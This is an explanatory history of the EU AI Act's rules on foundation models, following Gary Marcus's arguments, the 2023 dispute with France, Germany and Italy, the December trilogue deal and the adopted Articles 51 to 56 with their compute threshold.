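# Gary Marcus and the EU AI Act's Rules on Foundation Models

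## How foundation models became the sticking point, 2021 to November 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023. A few weeks earlier, the governments of France, Germany and Italy had put the whole law in doubt by objecting to binding rules for foundation models. These are large AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that a developer trains on broad data and that many different applications can then build on. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was among those who campaigned against the three governments.

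Marcus, born in 1970, is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. He has long criticised large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, as unreliable and limited in their understanding. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May he testified to the US Senate alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and called for regulation, including an international agency for AI. Altman backed the idea of an agency in the same session, which surprised Marcus.

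### What Marcus wanted by mid-2023

A few weeks after the hearing, in a 12 June blog post titled *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) listed what governments should do "at an absolute minimum". He wanted them to set up an approval process for any AI that a company deploys at large scale, with evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and to have independent outsiders audit it after release. He also wanted strong liability laws, labels on all machine-generated content, and a requirement that developers use copyrighted work only where the owner had opted in.

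Marcus's main fear was regulatory capture, in which officials serve the industry they are meant to regulate. He described it as "governments making rules that entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity". He thought Altman was at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but that this didn't matter because Microsoft could race ahead regardless. He said "We would never leave the pharmaceutical industry to entirely self-regulate itself", and argued that AI should be no different.

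Marcus did not mention the AI Act in this post or say whether approval should apply to models or to the products that run on them, the question that would later stall the European talks. Approval at the point of deployment suggests he meant products, though his complaint about transparency suggests models. Microsoft's Bing relied on GPT-4, and scientists outside the companies could not learn how GPT-4 worked or what data had gone into it. An audit confined to Bing would not have given them that information.

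### A law about uses

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI by what people do with it. It banned some uses, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones and asked only for transparency in some others. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15% of applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair at Grenoble. Most duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system (called the "user" in the draft), had fewer.

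All of this depends on someone being able to say what the system is for, and the developer of a foundation model often can't. The same model may end up in a bank, a school and a video game, and the developer may never hear about some of these uses. In its 2021 draft, the Commission treated such developers as parts suppliers and asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" only to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the firms that used the models. The Grenoble analysis points out that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, built for a single task such as classifying images. The arrangement is reasonable enough for those models, because a buyer who wants one task done can get the information needed for that task.

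Uuk dates the first warnings about the gap to a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and credits them partly to the Future of Life Institute, the AI-safety organisation where he works.

### From exclusion to tiers

The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, passes to a new government every six months, and that government drafts the compromises. Slovenia held it in late 2021. Its drafters proposed leaving "general purpose AI systems", a term that covers products as well as the models inside them, out of the law. Under the approach described in a progress report of 22 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), whoever gives a general purpose system a specific purpose and markets it for that purpose counts as the provider. A recital, reproduced a week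 later in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), stated that putting a general purpose system on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the law. Uuk remembers this step kindly, as the earliest hint that such systems needed their own treatment. That is true, but the treatment was an exclusion, and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also describes it as one.

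France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the rule. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted the Slovenian article and imposed duties on the provider of any general purpose system that *may* serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The provider would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity, and would check its own compliance. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt, as was any provider that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

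The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency and only days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position kept the French principle but left the details to a later implementing act. According to the Council of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), that act would specify how the high-risk requirements applied to general purpose systems, after a consultation and an impact assessment. The Grenoble analysis interprets this as a way to avoid a clash between member states whose views were drifting apart. The vote was unanimous, according to a Council of the EU note of January 2024, so France, Germany and Italy all supported the position.

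The European Parliament moved more slowly and could take ChatGPT into account. On 14 June 2023, two days after Marcus's post, it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The text now covered foundation models by name. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reports that it defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A new Article 28b required providers to identify and reduce the risks they could foresee, not only to people's health, safety and basic rights but also to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. They had to involve independent experts and document any remaining risks. Providers of generative models also had to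 design them to prevent illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.

The presidency of the Council of the EU explained in a note of 28 November 2023 that the Council wanted to regulate general purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, while the Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves, before anyone builds them into a system. The two positions had to be reconciled in the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree the text of a law.

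A compromise seemed to be forming in October. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested two tiers, with good practice such as documentation and testing for all foundation models and further obligations for some. This account is third-hand, from Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023). The Brussels news site Euractiv reported that the Spanish presidency circulated a worked-out version on 17 October. An industry statement of 24 October, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), describes this version as having three tiers. All foundation models would carry transparency duties. "Very capable" ones would carry more, including adversarial testing ("red-teaming") before release and outside audits afterwards. The remaining rules concerned general purpose systems.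 Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains that a provider who licensed such a system to firms with high-risk uses in mind would have to name the possible high-risk uses and give those firms the information they needed to comply.

According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), Spain's plan of 7 November would also give the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce some of the duties on foundation models, including by demanding access to a model. Negotiators had not settled which models counted as "very capable". One candidate measure was the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The Grenoble analysis reports that negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range.

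### The breakdown and the joint paper

The law firm Taylor Wessing dates the reversal to 9 November, when governments in the Council's telecommunications working party opposed any rules for foundation models. The next day the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical trilogue because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate, the trade outlet Table.Media reported in *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023). Kai Zenner, adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. He told the IAPP, in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, that at that moment he would have given the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%".

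France had led the opposition, with support from Germany and Italy. About a week later the three governments set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a short "non-paper" (EU jargon for an informal position paper). For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow principles the G7 had drawn up. The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer would describe what a model can do and where its limits lie. The card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. They said that an AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, that companies could report breaches to it, and that it should publish suspected violations.

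The governments would consider sanctions only after an observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting the fault. They would first carry out an analysis and an impact assessment. The three governments also rejected a two-tier approach, including the Spanish plan. Binding law would apply to applications, including general purpose systems.

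Meyer (2023) called this a U-turn in the Fortune article *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. That description is about half right. The Council had never agreed to an article on foundation models as such, and the three governments still accepted rules for general purpose systems, which they had voted for in December 2022. But the French presidency's text of May 2022 applied its duties even where a provider sold the system "as a pre-trained model". France had thus found binding duties at that level acceptable enough to draft in 2022, although a presidency drafts as a broker and its text is weak evidence of what its own government wants.

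### The governments' reasons

In their joint paper, the three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it "rather than in the technology itself". They reasoned that a model harms no one until somebody uses it, and that the Act already had rules for dangerous uses. They also argued that nobody had tried rules for foundation models before, and that codes and technical standards are easier to change than a statute. Franziska Brantner, state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, described the field to Reuters as "a technological and legal terrain that has not yet been defined" (*Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, 2023).

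France and Germany also argued that the Spanish plan would hurt home-grown developers, and two of those developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for that view. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology if it wanted to play in the "top AI league". The governments objected to tiered rules that would bind only the largest, mostly American, providers, even though such rules would seem to favour European newcomers. They feared that customers might trust the smaller European providers less if the code did not bind them, as The Decoder reported in *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* (2023).

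The second reason has some force, given how far apart the candidate thresholds were. The first is weaker than it looks, because every application built on a flawed model can inherit the flaw, and the firms downstream may be unable to see or repair it. European industry itself was divided over the industrial argument. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) surveyed the positions on 1 December and found that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, favoured requirements on foundation models. Most such firms buy models rather than build them, so a duty on the developer saves them work.

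### Why critics spoke of an exemption

Meyer illustrated the joint proposal with two OpenAI products. The binding rules would cover ChatGPT, an application, but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. This distinction matters more when another company builds on GPT-4 than when OpenAI makes both the model and the application. If a firm used GPT-4 to rank job applicants, it would be the provider of a high-risk system and responsible for that system's data and biases, even though OpenAI chose the training data. The three governments expected model cards to give such firms the information they lacked, but at first no authority could have fined OpenAI for an uninformative model card.

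Critics called the plan an "exemption" for this reason, though the three governments did not use that word. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Stanford CRFM, said that an exemption for foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". Jascha Bareis, in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), asked how a rule could be mandatory with no means of enforcing it, and described the plan as lofty principles without any external check. That slightly overstates the problem, since the governance body might have checked the cards and sanctions might eventually have followed. But "exemption" from binding rules fairly describes what a developer would have faced in the first years.

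On paper, the two sides wanted some of the same things. Voss, replying for the Parliament, said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". They disagreed about whether anyone could enforce those duties from the start, and whether the most capable models should also face tests and audits.

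Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quoted an anonymous parliament official who called the joint paper "a declaration of war". By 21 November, Table.Media saw no prospect of statutory rules on foundation models winning a qualified majority in the Council, the weighted vote that the law needed. On 28 November the Spanish presidency tried again with a draft that kept binding duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most capable, but let providers prove compliance through codes of practice. The draft also had a footnote with a reminder to mention model cards. The next political trilogue was due on 6 December, and European elections the following June left little time for another attempt.

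## Marcus's case against exempting foundation models, November 2023

Two days after the talks broke down, Marcus warned in *Crisis point in AI?* that the AI Act was in "serious jeopardy". The post was online by 11 November 2023, when the web developer Baldur Bjarnason linked to it. It consists of a subtitle, two sentences and a link to a message on X by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi.

The subtitle reads "Corporate capture threatens to derail EU AI Act". Marcus was more careful in the text, where he called the Act "potentially a direct victim of regulatory capture", meaning that governments do the bidding of those they are supposed to govern. He imagined people looking back on the harms of generative AI and wondering whether things would have gone better "had Macron and Scholz not blocked the planet's best effort" at restraining the tech companies. He did not mention Italy. He also gave no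 evidence of lobbying, so the charge depends on what others found.

### Was it capture?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels lobbying watchdog, published the fullest evidence in its report *Byte by byte* while the talks were still stuck. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. It also obtained position papers that companies had sent to member states. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for the most advanced models, and Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles.

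In March 2023, Microsoft urged the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not" the technology, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The three governments used nearly the same words eight months later. This is limited evidence of Microsoft's influence, because the Commission's 2021 draft also sorted AI by its uses.

The European start-ups had more direct access to their governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral, and Meyer describes him as a close ally of Macron who led the company's lobbying. O argued that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models, and he helped launch an open letter from 150 companies opposing the rules. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told O on X that former ministers should stay out of politics in their old field. In Germany,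 Aleph Alpha had funding from SAP and Bosch and keen support from the government.

One of two objections that readers raised in the comments on Marcus's blog was that the pressure came from Europe's "supposedly responsible" alternatives to big tech. The timing partly supports this. American companies were already lobbying on the Act in 2022, and France still drafted binding duties for pre-trained models. By November 2023, however, France had Mistral, which started in May of that year, raised €105 million within four weeks and employed eighteen people. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had invested in it. But those ties don't show that Mistral was lobbying on Google's behalf, and it had its own reasons to lobby.

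The companies' own papers further complicate the charge. On 13 October Microsoft asked for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models", whereas the three governments wanted no sanctions at first for any model. Aleph Alpha had also publicly accepted more regulation than its government later did. On 24 October it joined a statement by the European AI Forum that rejected a threshold based on computing power but accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. Under the statement, developers of closed models would also have faced testing by vetted outsiders before release and independent audits afterwards. About two weeks later, Germany was resisting binding rules of this kind. If the German government was simply following Aleph Alpha's wishes, the company must have asked for weaker rules in private than it did in public.

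The other objection was that declining to regulate cannot be regulatory capture, since there is no regulation to capture. Someone, possibly Marcus, replied that the governments were making the rules that "europe's largest AI players are insisting on, at their request". The reply is right about the concept, because officials can serve an industry by leaving a rule out. But Marcus had changed his definition. In June he had complained of rules that entrench incumbents, and an exemption to protect an eighteen-person start-up fits that description poorly, even if OpenAI and Google would have benefited from it too.

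His November definition fits better, but it applies only if the governments acted because companies asked them to. The governments also had an industrial policy. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe, and a minister who believes that may resist rules on home-grown models without being lobbied. The word "potentially" was therefore fair, but the subtitle went beyond what anyone had shown. The watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) had fewer doubts, later concluding that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with Big Tech, had "successfully captured the policy-making process".

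### The second post and the two letters

Marcus made a fuller case later in the month in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. He almost certainly published the post on 28 November, eight days before the next trilogue, because he describes one open letter as "released today" and Verfassungsblog gives that date for the letter.

The letter was addressed to the German government and followed a more general one published a few days earlier. Marcus names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Marietje Schaake as fellow signatories, but doesn't say whether each of them signed both letters. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Schaake is a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had signed an appeal against over-regulation with Cédric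 O, according to The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame*. Euronews (2023) covered a letter from the science NGO Atomium that came out the same week and was separate from both of Marcus's.

Most of the reasoning about foundation models is in the letters, which Marcus quoted at length, adding, "I would hope that all of this is obvious". He himself wrote mainly about politics, saying that the EU "needs to cut a deal" and that otherwise "we are all in trouble". He wrote that five years of negotiation might end with nothing, although the Commission had proposed the law only two and a half years earlier. He also accused big tech of wanting to exempt generative AI "from any regulation", an accusation that doesn't fit Microsoft's October paper.

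The post conflates the danger that the whole Act would fail with the danger that it would pass without binding rules for foundation models. The letters mostly address the second danger. Marcus's plea for compromise makes most sense as a response to the first, because a negotiator who insisted on the Parliament's full text might have ended up with no law.

### Who can find and repair a flaw

In the letter to Berlin, the signatories argue that only developers have access to a model's training data, the design of its guardrails and its likely vulnerabilities. They add that if developers don't deal with severe risks at the level of the model, those risks "won't be mitigated at all".

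Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, opposed regulating foundation models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", he wrote in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November. Mensch compared foundation models to C, a programming language that people can use to write malware. Governments ban the malware but not C, and he saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that called for different treatment.

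The comparison fails because a programmer who writes malware in C must already know how, whereas a foundation model may supply that knowledge. A model may also carry biases from its training data into every product that uses it. *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute's reply to a similar comparison with hammers, makes both points and adds that companies like OpenAI sell access to their models as products. Rules for high-risk applications, such as recruitment tools and medical devices, also wouldn't reach every misuse. For example, they wouldn't cover a criminal asking a chatbot for malicious code.

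Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected more convincingly that the developer of a model can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that other companies build on it. This counts against the letter's "at all". A hospital can have a doctor check a model's output, for instance, and the Future of Life Institute itself accepts that application developers can reduce factual mistakes. But the more general letter calls only for upstream developers to carry "some responsibility". That weaker claim still holds, because a company that rents access to a closed model can't retrain it or inspect its data.

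### One flaw in thousands of applications

In the general letter, the signatories called a foundation model a "single point of failure for thousands of downstream applications". Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) had already warned of "singular points of failure that can radiate harms". They also saw an advantage, since developers can concentrate on making a few models robust and every application then benefits. Both effects are reasons to direct some of the rules at the developer, because a repair does the most good there.

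But rules can make the concentration worse. If only a handful of rich companies can afford to comply, more of the economy will depend on their models. Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to inspect and change, had raised this worry about the Parliament's draft. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, from the German non-profit LAION and its supporters, said that treating all foundation models as high-risk "could entrench proprietary gatekeepers". It also argued that openness is a safety measure, because outside researchers can audit an open model. To that extent, the Berlin letter's claim about exclusive knowledge holds only for closed models.

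These developers mostly wanted lighter or different rules for open models, not an exemption for every foundation model. LAION's supporters wrote that they "champion AI oversight". Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* objected to a "one size fits all" approach, and EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and others asked for "proportional requirements". A tiered law addresses much of that complaint, so the developers' position is closer to Marcus's than to the three governments'.

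One hard case for tiered rules is a very capable model that is also open, because its developer has little control over what others do with it after release. According to Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, recommended against releasing the most capable models openly. Marcus does not discuss open models in either post.

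### Whether a code can bind anyone

The general letter dismissed codes of conduct as "voluntary – and therefore not enforceable". The letter to Berlin added that one unsafe model could endanger the public, so a consensus among companies would be too fragile to rely on.

This misdescribes the joint paper, which made its codes mandatory and ruled out sanctions only "in the first instance", as Agence Europe put it. The Future of Life Institute cited X, formerly Twitter, to show how weak codes can be, since X had left the EU's code on disinformation and the Commission could not stop it. That example is weaker than it looks, because the disinformation code was voluntary, unlike the codes in the joint proposal.

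Google researchers introduced model cards in 2019, and developers were already using them widely. Yet a Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that developers "rarely disclose adequate information" about their models' data, computing power and deployment. Making the cards compulsory would not by itself have made them more informative. The letters are therefore right to doubt that the plan would have changed much in its first years, although they are wrong to call it voluntary.

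Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's negotiators could accept a code alongside basic legal duties, such as a duty to give downstream companies the technical information they needed. The disagreement was over whether a code should replace the law or help companies comply with it.

### Fewer than twenty companies

In the general letter, the signatories argued that training a high-impact model is so expensive that a law aimed at such models would bind "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world", each capitalised at more than $100 million. Thousands of smaller businesses would benefit, because they could otherwise become "liability magnets" for flaws they had no means of repairing. Marcus agreed, saying that the heaviest burden should fall on a few "massively well-heeled companies".

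The number is plausible. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the think tank The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall in the top tier. It is less clear that Europe's newcomers would have avoided that tier. Mistral had raised more than $100 million and Aleph Alpha had reportedly raised $500 million, so a lack of money would not have kept either of them out. They therefore had some reason to fear the Spanish plan, even though its supporters said it would protect small companies.

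Industry groups also doubted that anyone could separate the most capable models from the rest. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), which national trade associations signed on 23 November, claims that "very capable" or "high-impact" models "cannot be measured". The European AI Forum argued that the computing power used in training has no fixed relation to the risk a model poses, that a small model can do serious damage, and that a company could design around a fixed compute threshold. Google (2023) suggested basing any additional tier on how well models perform.

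Developers can count the operations used in training, so "cannot be measured" is too strong, but it is unclear whether that count is a good enough guide to danger. On 1 December Stanford CRFM proposed tiers based instead on a model's impact on society, judged by figures such as the number of paying customers, users or high-risk systems that depended on it. The AI Office, a new EU body, would set the threshold and could change it quickly. Stanford CRFM conceded that some of these figures are hard to track for open models and did not say where the threshold should be. Measuring impact also has a drawback for Marcus's purposes, because a model could be dangerous before it was popular.

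DigitalEurope warned that a firm of 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market under the Act. But that figure is for a firm selling a product, the kind of firm the letters aimed to relieve. Stanford CRFM judged that each disclosure on its own list for model developers would add little cost, because developers already have most of the information. Its estimate excluded lawyers' fees and the cost of the heavier tier.

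Some of Marcus's readers sharpened the argument about incumbents, saying that if OpenAI and its rivals help write rules that only they can satisfy, regulation itself produces the capture he feared. Tiered rules are a reasonable answer as long as the threshold for the heavier tier is above what a newcomer can build. They work less well for a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, as Mistral was, because success would put it in that tier.

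### What Marcus would accept

Marcus called Spain's tiered approach the "obvious and correct compromise". He wanted "genuine requirements on (at least) the most capable foundation models", and suggested that a scientific committee might adjust the criterion over time, considering the size of models, changes in technology, newly identified risks and "the nature of deployment". He did not propose a figure for the threshold or say who would appoint the committee, even though he worried about capture. He took his view of the threshold from an email by Bengio, who held that the existing criterion was imperfect but that "some criterion" was far better than leaving foundation models out.

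This was much less than his "absolute minimum" of June. The November post leaves out the approval process, the liability laws and the copyright rule, though he had not necessarily given them up. With a week left before the trilogue, he was choosing among the outcomes still available. By including "the nature of deployment", he also made a partial concession to the governments' view that risk depends on use.

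Marcus lists misinformation, cybercrime, new bioweapons and bias as harms. The first three support his case more strongly than bias does, since someone may need only access to a capable general model to cause them. The Act's rules for high-risk applications already covered some bias, such as bias in hiring.

Marcus mentions runaway AI, the possibility that a system escapes human control, only once, with the qualification "if it's really a thing". Bengio and Hinton took that danger much more seriously and had said so publicly that year. They could still sign the same letters as Marcus because the passages he quotes refer to "severe risks" and threats to public safety, which people could accept without believing in runaway AI.

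## The December 2023 deal and the final rules

The last trilogue opened at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended shortly before midnight on Friday. Agence Europe counted more than 37 hours of talks. Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models in the first session, which lasted 22 hours, and spent Friday on banned practices and national security.

The negotiators agreed on a binding law that would require every developer of a foundation model to meet transparency rules. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, would also have to test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted were included only as a way to comply with the law.

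### Who gave way

The three governments lost on the main question. They had wanted codes in place of law, no sanctions at first and no tiers, and they got none of these. The Parliament gave up a good deal too. Its June position had obliged every provider to reduce risks and involve independent experts. Under the deal, only the top tier has to reduce risks, and outside experts are optional. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the outcome as close to a Commission text that tried to reconcile the Spanish tiers with the three governments' codes. That is a better description than the news service's judgment a day later that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed".

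The deal also differed from the draft that the Spanish presidency had sent to governments on 28 November. In that draft, reproduced in a note from the Council of the EU, every developer had to evaluate its model, and models were presumed to have high-impact capabilities starting at 10^26 FLOP. The negotiators limited the evaluation requirement to the top tier, added adversarial testing there, and lowered the threshold to 10^25.

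Open-source developers gained the most from the deal. On 7 December, the Reuters article *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) described a leaked compromise that might exempt their models from strict rules. The final deal exempted them, except for those that pose systemic risk or form part of a high-risk system.

In CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal*, Luca Bertuzzi, the journalist whose message Marcus had linked to in November, described a trade in which the Parliament got its rules for models and "in return" accepted an exemption for military AI and exceptions that let the police use biometric identification. The Council did best on Friday, after the negotiators had settled the rules for models. That order fits Bertuzzi's account but doesn't prove that anyone offered one set of concessions for the other.

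### "Added late in the text"

On 11 December President Macron told an audience in Toulouse that the EU's plans were "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). Yann LeCun of Meta wrote on X, almost certainly the next day, that the AI Act was "not over yet". In the post, which is in an archive on Hugging Face, he called regulating foundation models "a bad idea that was added late in the text" and said Macron's government had "rightfully fought against" it. A few days earlier he had congratulated the French, German and Italian governments "for not giving up on open source models".

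Marcus answered almost at once in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, calling the post a "flagrant lie". He thought LeCun was presenting the rules as "some kind of sneaky last minute move", and replied that the first mention of foundation models, "sometimes referred to as General Purpose AI", came from the French government in mid-May 2022.

If "late" means the last few weeks, LeCun was wrong. The Parliament had adopted rules for foundation models six months earlier, and France had proposed duties for general purpose systems a year before that. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* shows that the French definition even included open-source software, which makes LeCun's praise for Macron's government awkward. An X user raised the French proposal in a draft Community Note, a correction that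 appears under a post if enough raters find it helpful. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves the draft. Another user replied, in a note also kept by Birdwatch Archive, that Macron had probably changed his mind after meeting LeCun. The meeting this user linked to seems to have taken place in early December, a month after France turned against the rules and too late to explain the change.

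But on another reading LeCun was roughly right, because someone who had followed the Act from the start could fairly say that the rules for general-purpose models came late. The Commission's 2021 draft had almost nothing on such models, and the French text was mainly about systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm White & Case, traces rules for general-purpose *models* to the Parliament's position of June 2023. By then the proposal was more than two years old, and the trilogues began on the day the Parliament voted.

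Marcus's own date for the "first mention" is about six months too late. The Slovenian text that Open Future published on 29 November 2021 already named "general purpose AI systems", though only to exclude them, and gave examples of what they do, such as translation and answering questions. His date would be right for the first proposal to regulate them, since Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) dates the French text to 13 May. The French text is also weaker evidence against LeCun unless "foundation models" and "general purpose AI" are treated as the same thing.

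LeCun's post was misleading, but Marcus did not show that it was a lie. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and means to deceive, and Marcus offered no evidence of what LeCun believed. One of Marcus's readers suggested that LeCun "might simply not have been informed", or that the proposal was old but had been added to the draft late. Ignorance is unlikely, because LeCun had been commenting on the Act for weeks. His archived posts on Hugging Face show that in November he endorsed a statement in which Arthur Mensch of Mistral wrote that the Act in its early form "was a text about product safety". LeCun may well have believed Mensch's account.

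LeCun was right that it wasn't over. Another of Marcus's readers pointed out that there was no "actual text" yet, only a political agreement that officials still had to put into legal language. Officials had working papers, such as a *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) from the day the trilogue opened, but the Council of the EU did not send governments the final compromise text until 26 January 2024. France still objected that the threshold for systemic risk was too low and the duty to disclose training content too broad. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France dropped both objections before the ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February.

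### The rules as adopted

The Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that the final text no longer distinguishes foundation models from general-purpose AI. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The duties on providers took effect on 2 August 2025.

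Article 53 of the adopted Act applies to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including an account of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have opted out of text and data mining
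- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two duties. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk after considering its size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses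 use it.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack. The European Parliament had announced energy reporting as a duty for the top tier, but the final text makes it part of the technical documentation that Article 53 requires.

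Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice, the first of which came out in July 2025. Until European standards exist, a provider may rely on a code to show that it complies. A provider that does not join a code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. This answers the worry that a company could just leave a code, because its legal duties remain if it does.

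The Commission can fine a provider of a GPAI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% figure in many news reports applies to banned practices, such as social scoring.

### Which models cross the threshold

Engineers often estimate the computation needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

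A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is above the threshold:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same data, is below it:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With this much data, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model could also cross it at its current size if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. Under the Spanish draft of 28 November, which set the threshold at 10^26, the presumption would not have applied even to the larger model.

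In December 2023, hardly any model had been trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Center for AI Safety's *Progress on the EU AI Act* listed only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

### What Marcus got

Marcus got the binding rules he had asked for in November. The Commission can fine a developer and, if necessary, restrict a model or take it off the market. He also got the tiers, with a lower threshold than Spain had proposed on the day he published his post.

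The Act comes close to his third wish, a criterion that a scientific committee could adjust. The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and a scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can warn it about a particular model. The criteria for designating a model include two things Marcus had listed, model size and the nature of deployment. The panel can raise newly identified risks in its warnings. But it can't change the threshold, and the Commission chooses the panel's members.

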